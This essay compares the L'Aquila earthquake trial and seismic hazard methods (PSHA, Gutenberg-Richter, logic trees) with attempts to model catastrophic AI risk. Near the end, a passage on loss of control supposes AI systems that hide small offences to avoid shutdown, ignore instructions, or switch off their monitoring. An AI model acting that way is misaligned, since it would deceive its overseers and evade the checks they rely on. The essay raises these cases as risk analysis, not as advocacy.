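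A numerical probability would have made the last step harder, because "improbable" can mean one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. Boschi also answered a narrower question than the one people were asking when he made the comparison with 1703. Alexander gives the 1703 earthquake an estimated magnitude of 6.7, but the 2009 earthquake killed people in L'Aquila at a magnitude of 6.3.

The scientists were sometimes less careful than they appear in the table. In Salvatori's notes, Boschi says he would rule out the swarm being a prelude to larger events, which is close to an anti-alarm. Del Pinto remembered the experts agreeing that any further shocks would be about magnitude 4 and certainly no stronger.

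### The charge and the first verdict

The indictment names 37 people who died and five who were injured. It accuses the seven defendants of making an "approximate, generic and ineffective" assessment of the risk and of giving the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. The prosecutors argued that these failures led the victims to stay indoors on the night of 5 April although the tremors were getting stronger.

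The trial took 31 hearings. The judge, Marco Billi, wrote in his reasons that science was not on trial for failing to predict the earthquake. He accepted the defendants' arguments that nobody can predict an earthquake, that probabilistic forecasts are too uncertain to justify alarms, and that strong buildings are the best defence. But an Italian law of 1992 made the commissioners responsible for assessing and preventing risk. In Billi's view, they had gone no further than saying that earthquakes cannot be predicted, when they could still have analysed the risk.

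This is close to the distinction seismologists make between hazard and risk. The commissioners had discussed whether a large earthquake was likely, which is a question about hazard. Billi faulted them for leaving out exposure (how many people lived in L'Aquila) and vulnerability (how badly built their houses were). Selvaggi's lawyer objected that nobody can be negligent for not foreseeing an unforeseeable event. Billi replied that the legally relevant event was the loss of life, and that anyone could foresee that weak houses would kill people in an earthquake, whenever it came.

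Billi then had to show that the experts' words had caused deaths. They had said that no building had collapsed so far and that swarms keep to the same magnitude, and they had mentioned damage only to ceilings, chimneys and cornices. Billi reasoned that anyone who put these statements together would conclude that there was nothing to fear. He relied on an anthropological theory of "social representations" to connect that conclusion with what people did on the night of the earthquake (Crispi, *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, 2018). He sentenced all seven defendants to six years in prison. The prosecutor had requested four, according to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*.

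### Why only De Bernardinis stayed convicted

In November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists, calling Billi's reasoning "uncertain and fallacious". The law did not specify what a proper risk assessment had to contain, so in the judges' view he could not convict anyone for leaving something out. They reasoned that the commissioners had known for years that the city's buildings were weak and did not need to tell each other so. They also found that the gathering was not an official commission meeting, because too few members attended, and that there was no proof the scientists knew the department would use it to address the public.

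The appeal judges agreed with Billi that official reassurance had led some of the victims to stay indoors, but they blamed only De Bernardinis for it. Before hearing the experts, he had spoken on television for the department, which alone was responsible for informing the public. Relatives had testified that it was his remark about the discharge of energy that persuaded people they were safe. The judges upheld his conviction for 13 of the 29 deaths then at issue and reduced his sentence to two years, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. The sentence was suspended, according to the Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter*.

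The appeal judges' reasoning about the science was weaker. Billi had refused to judge seismology, but they held that he should have measured the experts against the knowledge of the time. They then decided that scientists had not taken seriously the idea that smaller earthquakes can trigger large ones until after L'Aquila. Yet Jordan and colleagues record that the national geophysics institute began issuing 24-hour aftershock forecasts, based on earthquake clustering, on the morning of 7 April. That was the day after the earthquake, so the institute's scientists very probably knew about clustering beforehand.

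The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, heard the case in November 2015. The appeals prosecutor, Romolo Como, wanted the scientists convicted for their silence, and asked why none of them had called the discharge theory nonsense. Giuseppina Fodaroni, the Court of Cassation's own prosecutor, answered that their message had been neutral and should have made De Bernardinis more cautious afterwards. After ten hours, the five judges confirmed the appeal verdict. They ruled that the scientists had a duty to give advice based on the best available science, while the civil protection authorities had to act on it and inform the public.

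In a separate trial, a court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016.

### Was science on trial?

Before the trial began, about 5,000 American scientists signed a petition against the charges. Alan Leshner, the head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, wrote to Italy's president that the charges were "unfair and naïve" and seemed to punish the scientists for not warning of an impending earthquake. After the verdict, commentators compared the defendants to Galileo. Thomas Jordan, who had chaired the international commission, said they were "simply doing their job". Ian Main, another member of the commission, said in an article republished by Scientific American that the risk of prosecution would discourage experts from giving honest opinions.

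Alexander, a disaster researcher who knows all seven defendants, thinks most of these critics had not read the case. He argues that the court tried the seven as public officials, for being superficial in a matter of life and death. Etienne and Palermo (2012), in *The L'Aquila earthquake case is not "science on trial"*, likewise thought the trial was about public communication. Imperiale and Vanclay go further and call the meeting a political stunt. They point out that Barberi and Mauro Dolce, another of the experts, each telephoned Bertolaso that evening to report that the meeting "went as instructed".

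The indictment supports Alexander's account of what the trial was about. But Main's worry was reasonable too, because Billi had given six scientists long sentences under a law that did not specify what they had to do. Alexander concedes that manslaughter may have been too serious a charge, and that it is hard to prove why somebody stayed in bed. Italian judges have since disagreed about that too. Il Sussidiario's *Sentenza choc terremoto L'Aquila* reports that, in a later civil case, an appeal court cleared the prime minister's office over the deaths of seven students and upheld a finding that the students had been incautious to sleep indoors.

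Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey thought the acquittals were right, but told Physics World that seismologists should not feel vindicated. In her view, they have to take responsibility for how their information reaches the public. The final ruling did not settle that problem, because it made the scientists responsible for the analysis and the officials for the message, but nobody had a duty to speak up when the message contradicted the analysis.

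### Who speaks about the danger from AI?

In AI, the same company often analyzes the risk and communicates it to the public. Developers test their own systems, decide what to publish about the results, and sell the systems. Their employees also give personal estimates, as Hubinger did on X, and the public has no official estimate to compare them with.

No government or international body appears to publish a probability of AI catastrophe. The first International AI Safety Report, for which 30 countries nominated advisers, described in 2025 how far experts disagree about losing control of AI, but gave no probability of its own. The British government's National Risk Register puts events such as pandemics into numerical bands of likelihood, but its 2023 edition listed AI among the long-term "chronic" risks, which have no band.

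Jordan and colleagues warn that a lack of official information invites informal predictions, which at L'Aquila came from Giuliani. Informal predictions about AI come from people with far better credentials, including Nobel laureates and the staff of leading laboratories, but listeners still have to choose between one person's figure and another's. Officials may then be tempted to respond as Bertolaso did, by assembling experts to calm the public. A body that published an estimate every few months, whether or not people were alarmed, would be harder to use in this way because its last estimate would already be public.

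People can just as easily make the officials' mistake with AI, concluding that there is no danger because the danger can't be predicted. Jensen Huang says that Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% rests on no research, and he may be right. But that wouldn't show that AI is safe, because if the estimate is a guess, the true probability could be higher or lower.

The case against De Bernardinis depended on frightened families in L'Aquila being able to protect themselves by sleeping in their cars. No household precaution would help against human extinction, so an estimate of AI risk would mainly be useful to governments and companies.

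A more basic difference is that Italy already had a long-term assessment. A national hazard map published in 2004 placed L'Aquila in one of the country's most dangerous zones, and Selvaggi reminded the appeal court that he and his colleagues had shown that map. From the 1980s until the mid-2000s, however, officials had classed the city as only a moderate earthquake risk. Alexander suspects they did this to keep building costs low. On 31 March 2009 the experts could have told the public that L'Aquila was always dangerous and was now somewhat more dangerous than usual. Nobody could give similar advice after an alarming AI incident, because there is no agreed estimate of the usual danger from AI.

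## How long-term earthquake hazard is calculated

The 2004 map marked L'Aquila as highly dangerous, although its makers did not know which fault would break there. As Jordan and colleagues report, the 2009 earthquake ruptured about 18 km of the Paganica fault. Geologists had recognized that fault as active but had mapped it only roughly, and it was missing from the national database of earthquake-producing faults. The map still marked the area as dangerous because the area lies in a belt about 30 km wide, along the central Apennines, with a long record of earthquakes.

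The mapmakers used probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), the standard method for calculating how likely a site is to experience shaking above each strength. An analyst lists everything nearby that could produce an earthquake, estimates how often each source produces earthquakes of each size and how hard they would shake the site, and adds up the results. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but several of the inputs are hard to know.

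### Why Cornell wanted a curve

In the 1960s, seismologists often gave engineers a single number for a building site, such as the "maximum credible" intensity of shaking. Cornell (1968), in *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis*, objected that nobody had properly defined these numbers. He also suspected that seismologists chose more cautious ones for more important buildings. He thought the engineer should decide how safe to make the building, since the engineer knew what the added safety would cost. That decision depends on how quickly the danger falls as the design gets stronger, which neither a single intensity nor a bare p(doom) can show. In Cornell's example of a site in Turkey, designing for shaking about 0.7 of a step higher on the Mercalli intensity scale would halve the yearly chance of an earthquake exceeding the design.

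Designing for the worst case does not avoid the problem, because one can always imagine a worse one. Baker (2015), in *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, points out that in parts of the eastern United States a magnitude 7.5 or 8 earthquake directly beneath a building is conceivable, however unlikely. Engineers used to design for the "Maximum Credible Earthquake" (MCE). MCE now stands for "Maximum Considered Earthquake", because larger earthquakes are also credible.

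### How often each source produces earthquakes

A source can be a known fault, which the analyst draws as a line or a plane, or an area in which earthquakes could start anywhere. Areas are useful where nobody can match past earthquakes to particular faults. In another of Cornell's examples, a site has two faults nearby, one with no recorded earthquakes. He assumed that this fault was about as active as the other, instead of treating it as harmless, because the two were geologically similar.

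For each source, the analyst then needs the rate of earthquakes of every size. Seismologists get it from the Gutenberg-Richter law:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude M or more. The constant a measures how active the region is overall, and b measures how quickly N falls as M rises. When b is close to 1, as it usually is, each one-unit increase in magnitude cuts the number of earthquakes to about a tenth, so a region has about 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more for each one of magnitude 6 or more.

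The Gutenberg-Richter law matters because any one region has too few large earthquakes to estimate their rate by counting. Even in Italy, where written records go back more than two thousand years, the catalogue rarely lists more than one significant earthquake per seismic region (Mulargia, Stark and Geller, 2017, *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*). Mulargia, Stark and Geller want seismologists to abandon PSHA, but their data fit the law well. Their Italian catalogue has 20,547 earthquakes since 1981, is complete above magnitude 2.5, and has a b of 0.99. Those figures imply about 22 earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or more, and the catalogue has 19. The law also fits data from California, where *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (2026) found that the forecast mix of magnitudes agreed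 with the earthquakes that followed.

A catalogue is complete above a given magnitude if it contains every earthquake of at least that size. Catalogues based on instruments go back only to about 1900, and Mulargia and colleagues consider them reliable only from about 1960. Older records tend to leave out small earthquakes. An analyst who ignores the gaps will underestimate how common small earthquakes are, and therefore underestimate b.

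This may have happened in Cornell's Turkish example, which used a b of 0.644 from a 1,953-year record. That value implies about 19 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more for each one of magnitude 7 or more, compared with 100 for a b of 1. Combining the low b with a complete modern count of magnitude 5 earthquakes would therefore predict about five times as many of magnitude 7 or more as a b of 1 would. The usual remedy is to count earthquakes of each size only over the years in which the record is complete for that size.

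The law must also fail at very large magnitudes, because if it held for ever-larger earthquakes, the total energy they released would be infinite. Many analysts therefore set a maximum magnitude for each source, based on the size of the fault. Mulargia and colleagues prefer a "corner magnitude", above which earthquakes remain possible but their frequency falls much faster with magnitude than the law implies. They warn against using the largest earthquake on record as the maximum, because a short record may not include the largest one the fault can produce.

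The choice of maximum magnitude hardly affects the estimate for moderate shaking, but it can make a large difference for very strong shaking. Baker gives the example of a source 10 km from a site, with magnitudes between 5 and 8. Fewer than 1% of its earthquakes reach magnitude 7. By his figures, these cause about 3% of the cases in which the ground acceleration exceeds 0.2 g (a fifth of the acceleration of gravity), but about half of the cases in which it exceeds 1 g. Setting the maximum at 7 would therefore leave out about half of the cases above 1 g.

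### From earthquakes to shaking

Seismologists next estimate how hard each possible earthquake would shake the site. They use a ground-motion model fitted to thousands of recordings from past earthquakes. The model takes the earthquake's magnitude, its distance from the site and details such as soil type, and gives a probability for each level of shaking.

The range is wide. In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, instruments between 1 and 3 km from the fault recorded anything from 0.15 g to more than 1 g on the same measure of shaking. The logarithms of such recordings follow a bell curve, so the chance of exceeding a level x is

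P(IM > x | m, r) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ)

IM stands for "intensity measure", the quantity the engineer cares about, often peak ground acceleration. The vertical bar means "given", m is the magnitude and r is the distance. μ is the average logarithm of the shaking for that magnitude and distance, σ is the spread around it, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. In a simple old model that Baker uses for teaching, a magnitude 6.5 earthquake 10 km away has an even chance of exceeding 0.38 g and about a 4% chance of exceeding 1 g. An analyst who used only the middle estimate of 0.38 g would conclude that this earthquake could never produce 1 g.

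### The hazard integral

PSHA combines these pieces in one formula:

λ(x) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∫∫ P(IM > x | m, r) fᵢ(m) gᵢ(r) dr dm

- λ(x) is the result: how many times a year, on average, shaking at the site exceeds x.
- Σᵢ means "add up over all sources", with i as the number of the source.
- νᵢ is how many earthquakes a year source i produces above some minimum magnitude, often 5, below which engineers expect no serious damage.
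- fᵢ(m) is the probability density of magnitudes, meaning how source i's earthquakes divide among the possible sizes. It usually comes from the Gutenberg-Richter law.
- gᵢ(r) is the same for distances. It depends on the shape of the source, usually on the assumption that an earthquake is equally likely anywhere along it.
- P(IM > x | m, r) comes from the ground-motion model.
- The two integral signs, with dr and dm, mean "add up over every distance and every magnitude", from the minimum to the maximum.

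For each source, the double integral is the chance that its next earthquake shakes the site harder than x. Multiplying that chance by νᵢ gives a yearly rate. Repeating the calculation for many values of x produces the hazard curve, which falls steeply as the shaking gets stronger.

For example, hazard might be calculated for one chosen level of shaking at a site affected by two earthquake sources. Source A produces frequent earthquakes, most of them small, while source B produces rare, large ones.

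| Source | Earthquakes a year | Chance that each exceeds the chosen shaking | Exceedances a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 5% | 0.001 |
| B | 0.002 | 50% | 0.001 |
| Both | 0.022 | | 0.002 |

The two contribute equally, although A has ten times as many earthquakes. The formula that converted Hubinger's ten-year figure into a yearly rate can also convert a yearly rate into a probability over a longer period. At a rate of 0.002 a year, the chance of at least one exceedance in 50 years is 1 − exp(−0.002 × 50), or about 9.5%.

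Engineers usually design ordinary buildings for the level of shaking that Italy's national map shows, which has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. *Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis at regional and national scale* (2020) explains that the 50-year period reflects engineers' needs rather than a scientific requirement. The average gap between exceedances, called the return period, is about 475 years at this level. The shaking chosen in the example has a return period of 500 years, so the design level for this site would be very slightly weaker. Such shaking does not come regularly every 475 years, and the chance that it comes at least once in that time is only 63%.

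Baker illustrates the curve with two faults. The first produces a magnitude 6.5 earthquake 10 km from the site once a century on average, and the second produces a magnitude 7.5 earthquake 20 km away once in 500 years. Shaking above 0.38 g has about a 28% chance of occurring in 50 years, and the first fault accounts for 77% of that hazard. Shaking above 1 g has less than a 4% chance, and the first fault's share drops to 58%. Above about 1.5 g, the second fault contributes more. Seismologists call this breakdown deaggregation, and engineers use it to identify which earthquake matters most for the level of shaking a building must withstand.

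### Keeping chance and ignorance apart

Even if seismologists knew source B's exact earthquake rate, they could not say whether its next earthquake would come this century. They call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty, and the hazard integral already includes it. They may also be wrong about the rate. This epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and better data can reduce it.

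Analysts use a logic tree to account for what they don't know. The weight on each branch reflects how strongly they believe that branch best describes reality. Each complete path through the tree has its own hazard curve.

Suppose some geologists think source B produces 0.002 earthquakes a year and others think 0.006, and the analysts give these views weights of 70% and 30%. The total exceedance rate is 0.002 a year on the first branch and 0.004 on the second, which gives a 9.5% or an 18% chance of exceedance in 50 years. The weighted average rate is 0.0026 a year, which gives a chance of about 12% over the same period. Neither group believes the chance is 12%, so anyone who publishes that figure should also publish the results for both branches.

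Official maps normally use this weighted average. Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024) note in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* that the average is usually higher than the median, because a few branches give very high hazard. In the example, the median is 9.5%. Using the average adds caution where knowledge is poor, but it also means the published hazard can fall when scientists learn more, even if the actual danger has not changed.

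The weights have to add up to 100%, so the method assumes that one of the branches is at least close to the truth. Anything the experts leave out gets a probability of zero. Adding more experts does not help much if they all learned the same mistaken theory.

Mulargia and colleagues reject logic trees completely. They argue that relying on expert opinion shows the exercise is unscientific, since a high-school student and a Nobel laureate would calculate the same gravitational force from the same data. This fairly describes how far seismology is from that kind of physics. But people will go on building in earthquake zones, and an engineer who refuses to weigh rival models has to pick one, which gives it a weight of 100%.

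### Tohoku and other maps that failed

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off the Tohoku coast of Japan sent a tsunami over 10-metre sea walls and left more than 19,000 people dead or missing. *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) compares the disaster with the Japanese government's expectations. Government advisers had estimated a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off that coast within 30 years. The 2011 earthquake released about 150 times as much energy. The 2010 national hazard map gave the area less than a 0.1% chance over 30 years of shaking as strong as it experienced within two years.

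The mapmakers had assumed that the segments of the undersea trench would break separately, but five broke together. The assumption seemed safe because a 1980 theory held that magnitude 9 earthquakes happen only where young sea floor slides quickly under another plate. The world has fewer than one such earthquake per decade, so the pattern behind the theory was a coincidence in a short record. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake had already contradicted the theory by reaching magnitude 9.3 where the predicted maximum was about 8. Geologists had also found evidence that a large tsunami struck the Tohoku coast in 869, but the map reflected neither this evidence nor the Sumatra earthquake.

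Stein and colleagues list other failures. Maps showed low hazard where the 2008 Wenchuan and 2010 Haiti earthquakes struck, because mapmakers relied on recent earthquakes and there had been few in either place. GPS measurements showed that strain was building up in both. In February 2011, an earthquake shook Christchurch, New Zealand, harder than the map implied any earthquake would in the next 10,000 years. Stein and colleagues blame such failures on bad physics, bad assumptions, bad data or bad luck. They ask mapmakers to publish their uncertainties and to test each map against a very simple one, such as a map with the same hazard everywhere in the region.

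An earthquake hazard map can fail through bad luck alone. If a map shows the level of shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, shaking should exceed that level at about a tenth of all places in that time, and the cases that make the news are the ones where people died. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that judging maps only by large earthquakes that happened is biased against the maps. In *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations* (2018), Vanneste, Stein and colleagues simulated earthquakes that followed a map's assumptions exactly, and the occasional large one still produced much stronger shaking than the map showed. By the same reasoning, the 2009 earthquake does not prove that the 2004 Italian map was right.

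For Tohoku, though, the mapmakers had ruled out a magnitude 9 earthquake when there was already evidence that one could happen, so luck is not a good explanation.

Geller had gone further than his co-authors in 2011. He wanted the map and its methods discarded, noting that the earthquakes that had killed ten or more people in Japan since 1979 had all struck places with relatively low probabilities on the map. Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, replied that this confuses observations of where earthquakes occur with calculations of how hard the ground will shake. Their objection is reasonable, because a list of deadly earthquakes also reflects where people live and how well they build. A test of a hazard map has to count how often shaking exceeded the mapped level across all sites, including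 those where it stayed below that level. But their objection does not explain the map's error at Tohoku, where the shaking itself was far stronger than expected.

### Do the probabilities mean anything?

Mulargia and colleagues think the problem is more basic than bad inputs. An earthquake catalogue gives the frequency of past earthquakes. That frequency can be used to estimate a probability only if a stable random process produces the earthquakes, as throwing a die produces numbers, and they see no evidence that one does.

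Roger Musson, their main opponent, compares the problem to testing a die. He wrote in 2012 that one would ideally observe the same year in 100,000 parallel universes and count how often the shaking passed a given level. Nobody can do that, but a computer can simulate those years from what seismologists know about where and how often earthquakes occur. Mulargia and colleagues call this circular, because the simulation assumes the random process whose existence is in question.

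They are right that simulating a model cannot show that the model is true. Vanneste and colleagues make the same distinction. Their simulations verified that PSHA's calculations are correct, but whether a map forecasts real shaking is a separate and harder question. But a probability can be useful without being a physical property of the rock. If shaking exceeds the 10% level at roughly 10% of places, engineers can rely on the map.

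The standard, time-independent calculation assumes that earthquakes occur independently of one another at a constant average rate, a pattern called a Poisson process. Real earthquakes cluster, so analysts remove foreshocks and aftershocks from the catalogue before estimating the rate. Mulargia and colleagues consider this indefensible because aftershocks can also destroy buildings, as the one that struck Christchurch did.

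Cornell knew that his assumption ignored swarms and aftershocks, and he defended it only for the rare, large earthquakes that matter most to engineers. *Occurrence of major earthquakes is as stochastic as smaller ones* (2026) supports him on that point. In lake and sea-floor sediments from Nepal, New Zealand, Indonesia, Chile and the Pacific coast of North America, the gaps between traces of major ancient earthquakes fit the Poisson pattern. The assumption therefore looks reasonable for long-term hazard, but it is useless for judging the risk in a week like the one before the L'Aquila earthquake, when a swarm was under way.

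Mulargia and colleagues also criticize the characteristic earthquake model, in which a fault repeatedly produces earthquakes of about the same size at fairly regular intervals. This model failed at Parkfield, and their case against it is strong. But PSHA does not depend on it. As Baker notes, an analyst who prefers the Gutenberg-Richter law only has to change fᵢ(m) in the hazard integral. The published reply, *Comments on 'Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?'* (2018), says that one of the criticized studies was meant to test whether hazard could be estimated without the characteristic model.

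Mulargia and colleagues also suspect that PSHA survives because it protects people from blame. Consultants supply the inputs to the calculation, and if a building designed to the result collapses, everyone involved can say they followed the standard procedure. They would rather start with the weakest buildings and tell the public openly that no design is completely safe. Both suggestions are hard to disagree with after L'Aquila, but someone still has to decide how strong new buildings should be.

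### Comparing the maps with past shaking

Salditch, Stein and colleagues checked hazard maps for five countries against centuries of written reports of earthquake damage. For each map, they calculated what share of places should have had shaking above the mapped level at least once during the period of the records, then compared that with the share that did.

| Map | Years of records | Expected share | Actual share |
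|---|---|---|---|
| California, 475-year | 162 | 29% | 6% |
| Japan, 475-year | 510 | 66% | 27% |
| Nepal, 475-year | 379 | 55% | 7% |
| France, 475-year | 507 | 66% | 34% |
| Italy, 2,500-year | 1,008 | 33% | 3% |

All five maps seemed to greatly overstate the hazard in this comparison, although critics had complained after the Tohoku earthquake that the maps understated it. Both could be true, because the critics had picked out the worst surprises, while this comparison also counted the places where little had happened.

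Most of the discrepancy probably comes from the equations used to compare the maps with historical records. The maps give acceleration, while earthquake historians estimate intensity from descriptions of cracked walls and fallen chimneys in old chronicles. The equations that convert acceleration to intensity work well for average shaking but give intensities that are too high for unusually strong shaking. Correcting them in California removed 40 to 70% of the discrepancy. Differences in local soil did not explain it, and gaps in the catalogue explained only 10 to 15%.

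In Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred?* (2024), Stein, the lead author of the 2012 critique, says that the team suspected serious problems with the maps when it began the project ten years earlier, but now sees "no fundamental problem with them". This conclusion is about the method, and Salditch and colleagues accept that any particular map may still be wrong. They have tested the correction only in California, but expect it to work elsewhere because researchers derived the other equations in the same way.

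Instruments avoid the conversion problem, but their records are short. *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* (2023) checked three Italian models, including the one from 2004, against about fifty years of recordings from 143 stations. The three did about equally well, although their maps look different. All of them predicted too much of the most frequent shaking but were compatible with the records of rarer shaking. That compatibility is weak evidence that the models are right about rarer shaking, because even if every station had run for the full fifty years, one would expect only about 14 of them to record shaking above the 475-year level, and about three above the 2,475-year level. With so few expected, a model that put the rarest shaking at twice its true rate could easily pass.

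## Whether AI harms can be given a hazard curve

A hazard curve for AI would show how likely AI is to kill at least a given number of people within a stated period, with that number ranging from one to everyone alive. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% in ten years would be one point at the far end. To draw the rest, an analyst would need the four inputs of a seismic calculation, but for AI there is only a weak substitute for each.

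| Input | For earthquakes | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of past events | instrument records and old chronicles | databases of reported incidents, with no catastrophe among them |
| List of sources | mapped faults and areas of past activity | experts' lists of threats, which overlap and may have gaps |
| Rate of events by size | the Gutenberg-Richter law | no agreed scale of size and no tested law |
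| Path from event to damage | models fitted to thousands of recordings | chains of steps, with probabilities based mostly on judgment |

An analyst can work around these gaps in two ways. One is to count the small incidents that have already happened and extrapolate to larger ones, as seismologists do with the Gutenberg-Richter law. The other is to list the steps that might lead to a disaster and estimate the probability of each, as nuclear engineers do for reactors.

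### Counting small incidents

The AI Incident Database holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). A thousand earthquakes would be a useful start for a seismologist, because seismographs record them automatically and the seismologist would know above what magnitude the list was complete. An AI incident enters a database only if somebody notices it, blames AI for it and reports it, so it is harder to tell how complete the list is at any level of severity.

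*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes several gaps in such records. Developers publicize good examples more readily than failures. Many incident reports omit which AI capability was involved, and estimates of the damage vary widely between sources. The systems that track software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's part in an attack, even when other sources confirm it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) notes that cybercriminals rarely reveal their failed attempts and that victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

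Missing small incidents can badly distort an estimate of how often large ones happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that a database lists 1,000 incidents a year costing at least $100,000, of which 100 cost at least $1 million. The number falls by a factor of ten when the loss grows tenfold. If that pattern continues for six more steps, a loss of at least $1 trillion should happen 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. Now suppose the database missed another 1,000 incidents a year, all costing between $100,000 and $1 million. The number then falls by a factor of 20 at each step, and the trillion-dollar loss should happen once in 640,000 years.

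Seismologists have the same problem with old earthquake catalogues, but they extrapolate over a smaller range and can sometimes check the result. In Italy, the Gutenberg-Richter law held over three steps of magnitude, from 2.5 to 5.5. If each step is a tenfold increase in deaths, there are almost ten steps between an AI incident that kills one person and one that kills everyone.

The mix of small and large incidents may also be changing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, finds that incidents seem to be getting rarer per unit of use while the largest losses grow. It contrasts a 2022 case, in which an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, with the growing number of lawsuits over deaths by 2026. If developers make little effort to control the worst cases, losses could become heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous ones would account for most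 of the expected total. Selling more policies would not protect an insurer then, because one loss might exceed all its other business combined. The paper warns of this trend but does not fit a curve to losses. A single curve fitted to the past five years of incidents would average over AI systems that differ greatly from one another and from the next ones.

### A Gutenberg-Richter test on language models

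*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) applied the Gutenberg-Richter law to the mistakes of language models. Wang put 10,000 questions to each of 21 open-weight models. Other language models scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication), and three human raters checked a sample. Wang then treated the scores as magnitudes and estimated b for each model.

Models with the same error rate can differ in how severe their errors are, and a company choosing between them on error rate alone would miss this difference. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%, but their b values were 0.66 and 1.12. In the upper part of the scale, the number of errors fell with each extra point of severity, to between a fourth and a fifth of its previous value for DeepSeek-V3.2 and to about a thirteenth for Ministral-14B.

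Wang also tested whether small errors can predict large ones, using criteria he registered in advance. He fitted the law to each model's errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The prediction came within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and was too low for the other 17. The predicted ranking of the models also correlated only weakly with the actual ranking, at 0.44.

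The failure arose mainly because hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, and nothing in the easy questions showed how many more. The slope was similar for both, with b averaging 0.92 for easy questions and 0.96 for hard ones. In the terms of the Gutenberg-Richter law, a changed while b stayed roughly the same. A forecast of AI disasters could easily fail in the same way, because the systems that might cause one will probably be working on harder tasks, with more freedom, than those that caused the incidents on record.

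Wang's scale also shows how important it is to have a real measure of size. Earthquake magnitude reflects a physical quantity, while the distance between scores of 2 and 3 on Wang's scale is a matter of convention. When Wang merged his nine levels into five, the new ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.16 with the old one. A pure power law was not the best fit for any of the 21 models. A fabricated court ruling does no harm until somebody relies on it, so even a perfect curve of errors would not measure damage.

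### Would a large disaster come from the same process?

Extrapolation works for earthquakes because large ones seem to start the same way as small ones. Whether this is also true of AI disasters depends on the kind of disaster.

A hazard curve is fairly plausible for misuse and accidents. A criminal who uses AI to defraud one company can use the same tools on a thousand, and the main limits on the damage are effort and the quality of the victims' defences. If many hospitals or banks rely on the same faulty system, a large accident may consist of many small ones happening at once.

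Even in cybercrime, the largest losses can have different causes from smaller ones. A ransomware gang breaks into one company at a time, encrypts its files and demands money. WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017, were worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* gives worms their own risk model. An analyst with a complete record of ransomware losses would still know little about how often somebody will release a worm.

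The assumption that small incidents indicate the likelihood of large ones is least plausible for loss of control. Many of today's incidents happen because an AI system is not good enough, as when a chatbot makes up a policy, but a system that took power from people would have to be very capable. As AI improves, failures from incompetence should become rarer, so the incident record could improve while the danger of losing control grows. Unlike a geological fault, an AI system that expected people to shut it down after a small offence would also have a reason not to commit one.

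People who expect a gradual loss of control could reply that smaller failures of control would come first, such as systems ignoring instructions or switching off their monitoring, and that researchers could grade and count these. Such incidents would be valuable evidence, just as a small earthquake on an unmapped fault shows that the fault is active. But they raise the same problem as possible foreshocks, because no record shows how often they grow into a catastrophe.

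Another reason for doubt is mathematical. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) connects heavy-tailed outcomes with bifurcations, points at which a small change in a system makes it jump to a different kind of behaviour. He notes that knowing how an AI system's parameters vary is not automatically enough to know how catastrophes are distributed. If AI systems have such thresholds, incidents from below a threshold are a poor guide to what happens above it.

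A catalogue is therefore of little use for loss of control. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) concludes that early risk models will have to depend heavily on expert elicitation, which uses structured procedures to obtain probabilities from experts.

### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Nuclear engineers had a similar problem in the 1970s, when there had been too few serious reactor accidents to estimate their probability by counting them. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which broke possible accidents into smaller failures and combined their probabilities. Jackson and colleagues call the study the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees.

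A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards. For example, a reactor core overheats if the main cooling fails AND the backup fails. The backup fails if its pump breaks OR somebody has left a valve closed. For an AND, the engineer multiplies the probabilities, provided the failures are independent. For an OR, the engineer adds them and subtracts the chance that both happen.

An event tree starts with a first failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches on what happens next, such as whether the emergency cooling starts and whether the containment building holds. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome and has its own probability. An engineer can add up the probabilities of all the paths that end in at least a given amount of damage, which would give one point on a hazard curve.

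A Bayesian network is more flexible. The modeller draws each uncertain quantity as a node and adds arrows from the quantities that influence it. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values those influences can take. The modeller can update one node with new evidence, such as a test showing that an AI system can write working malware, and recalculate the others.

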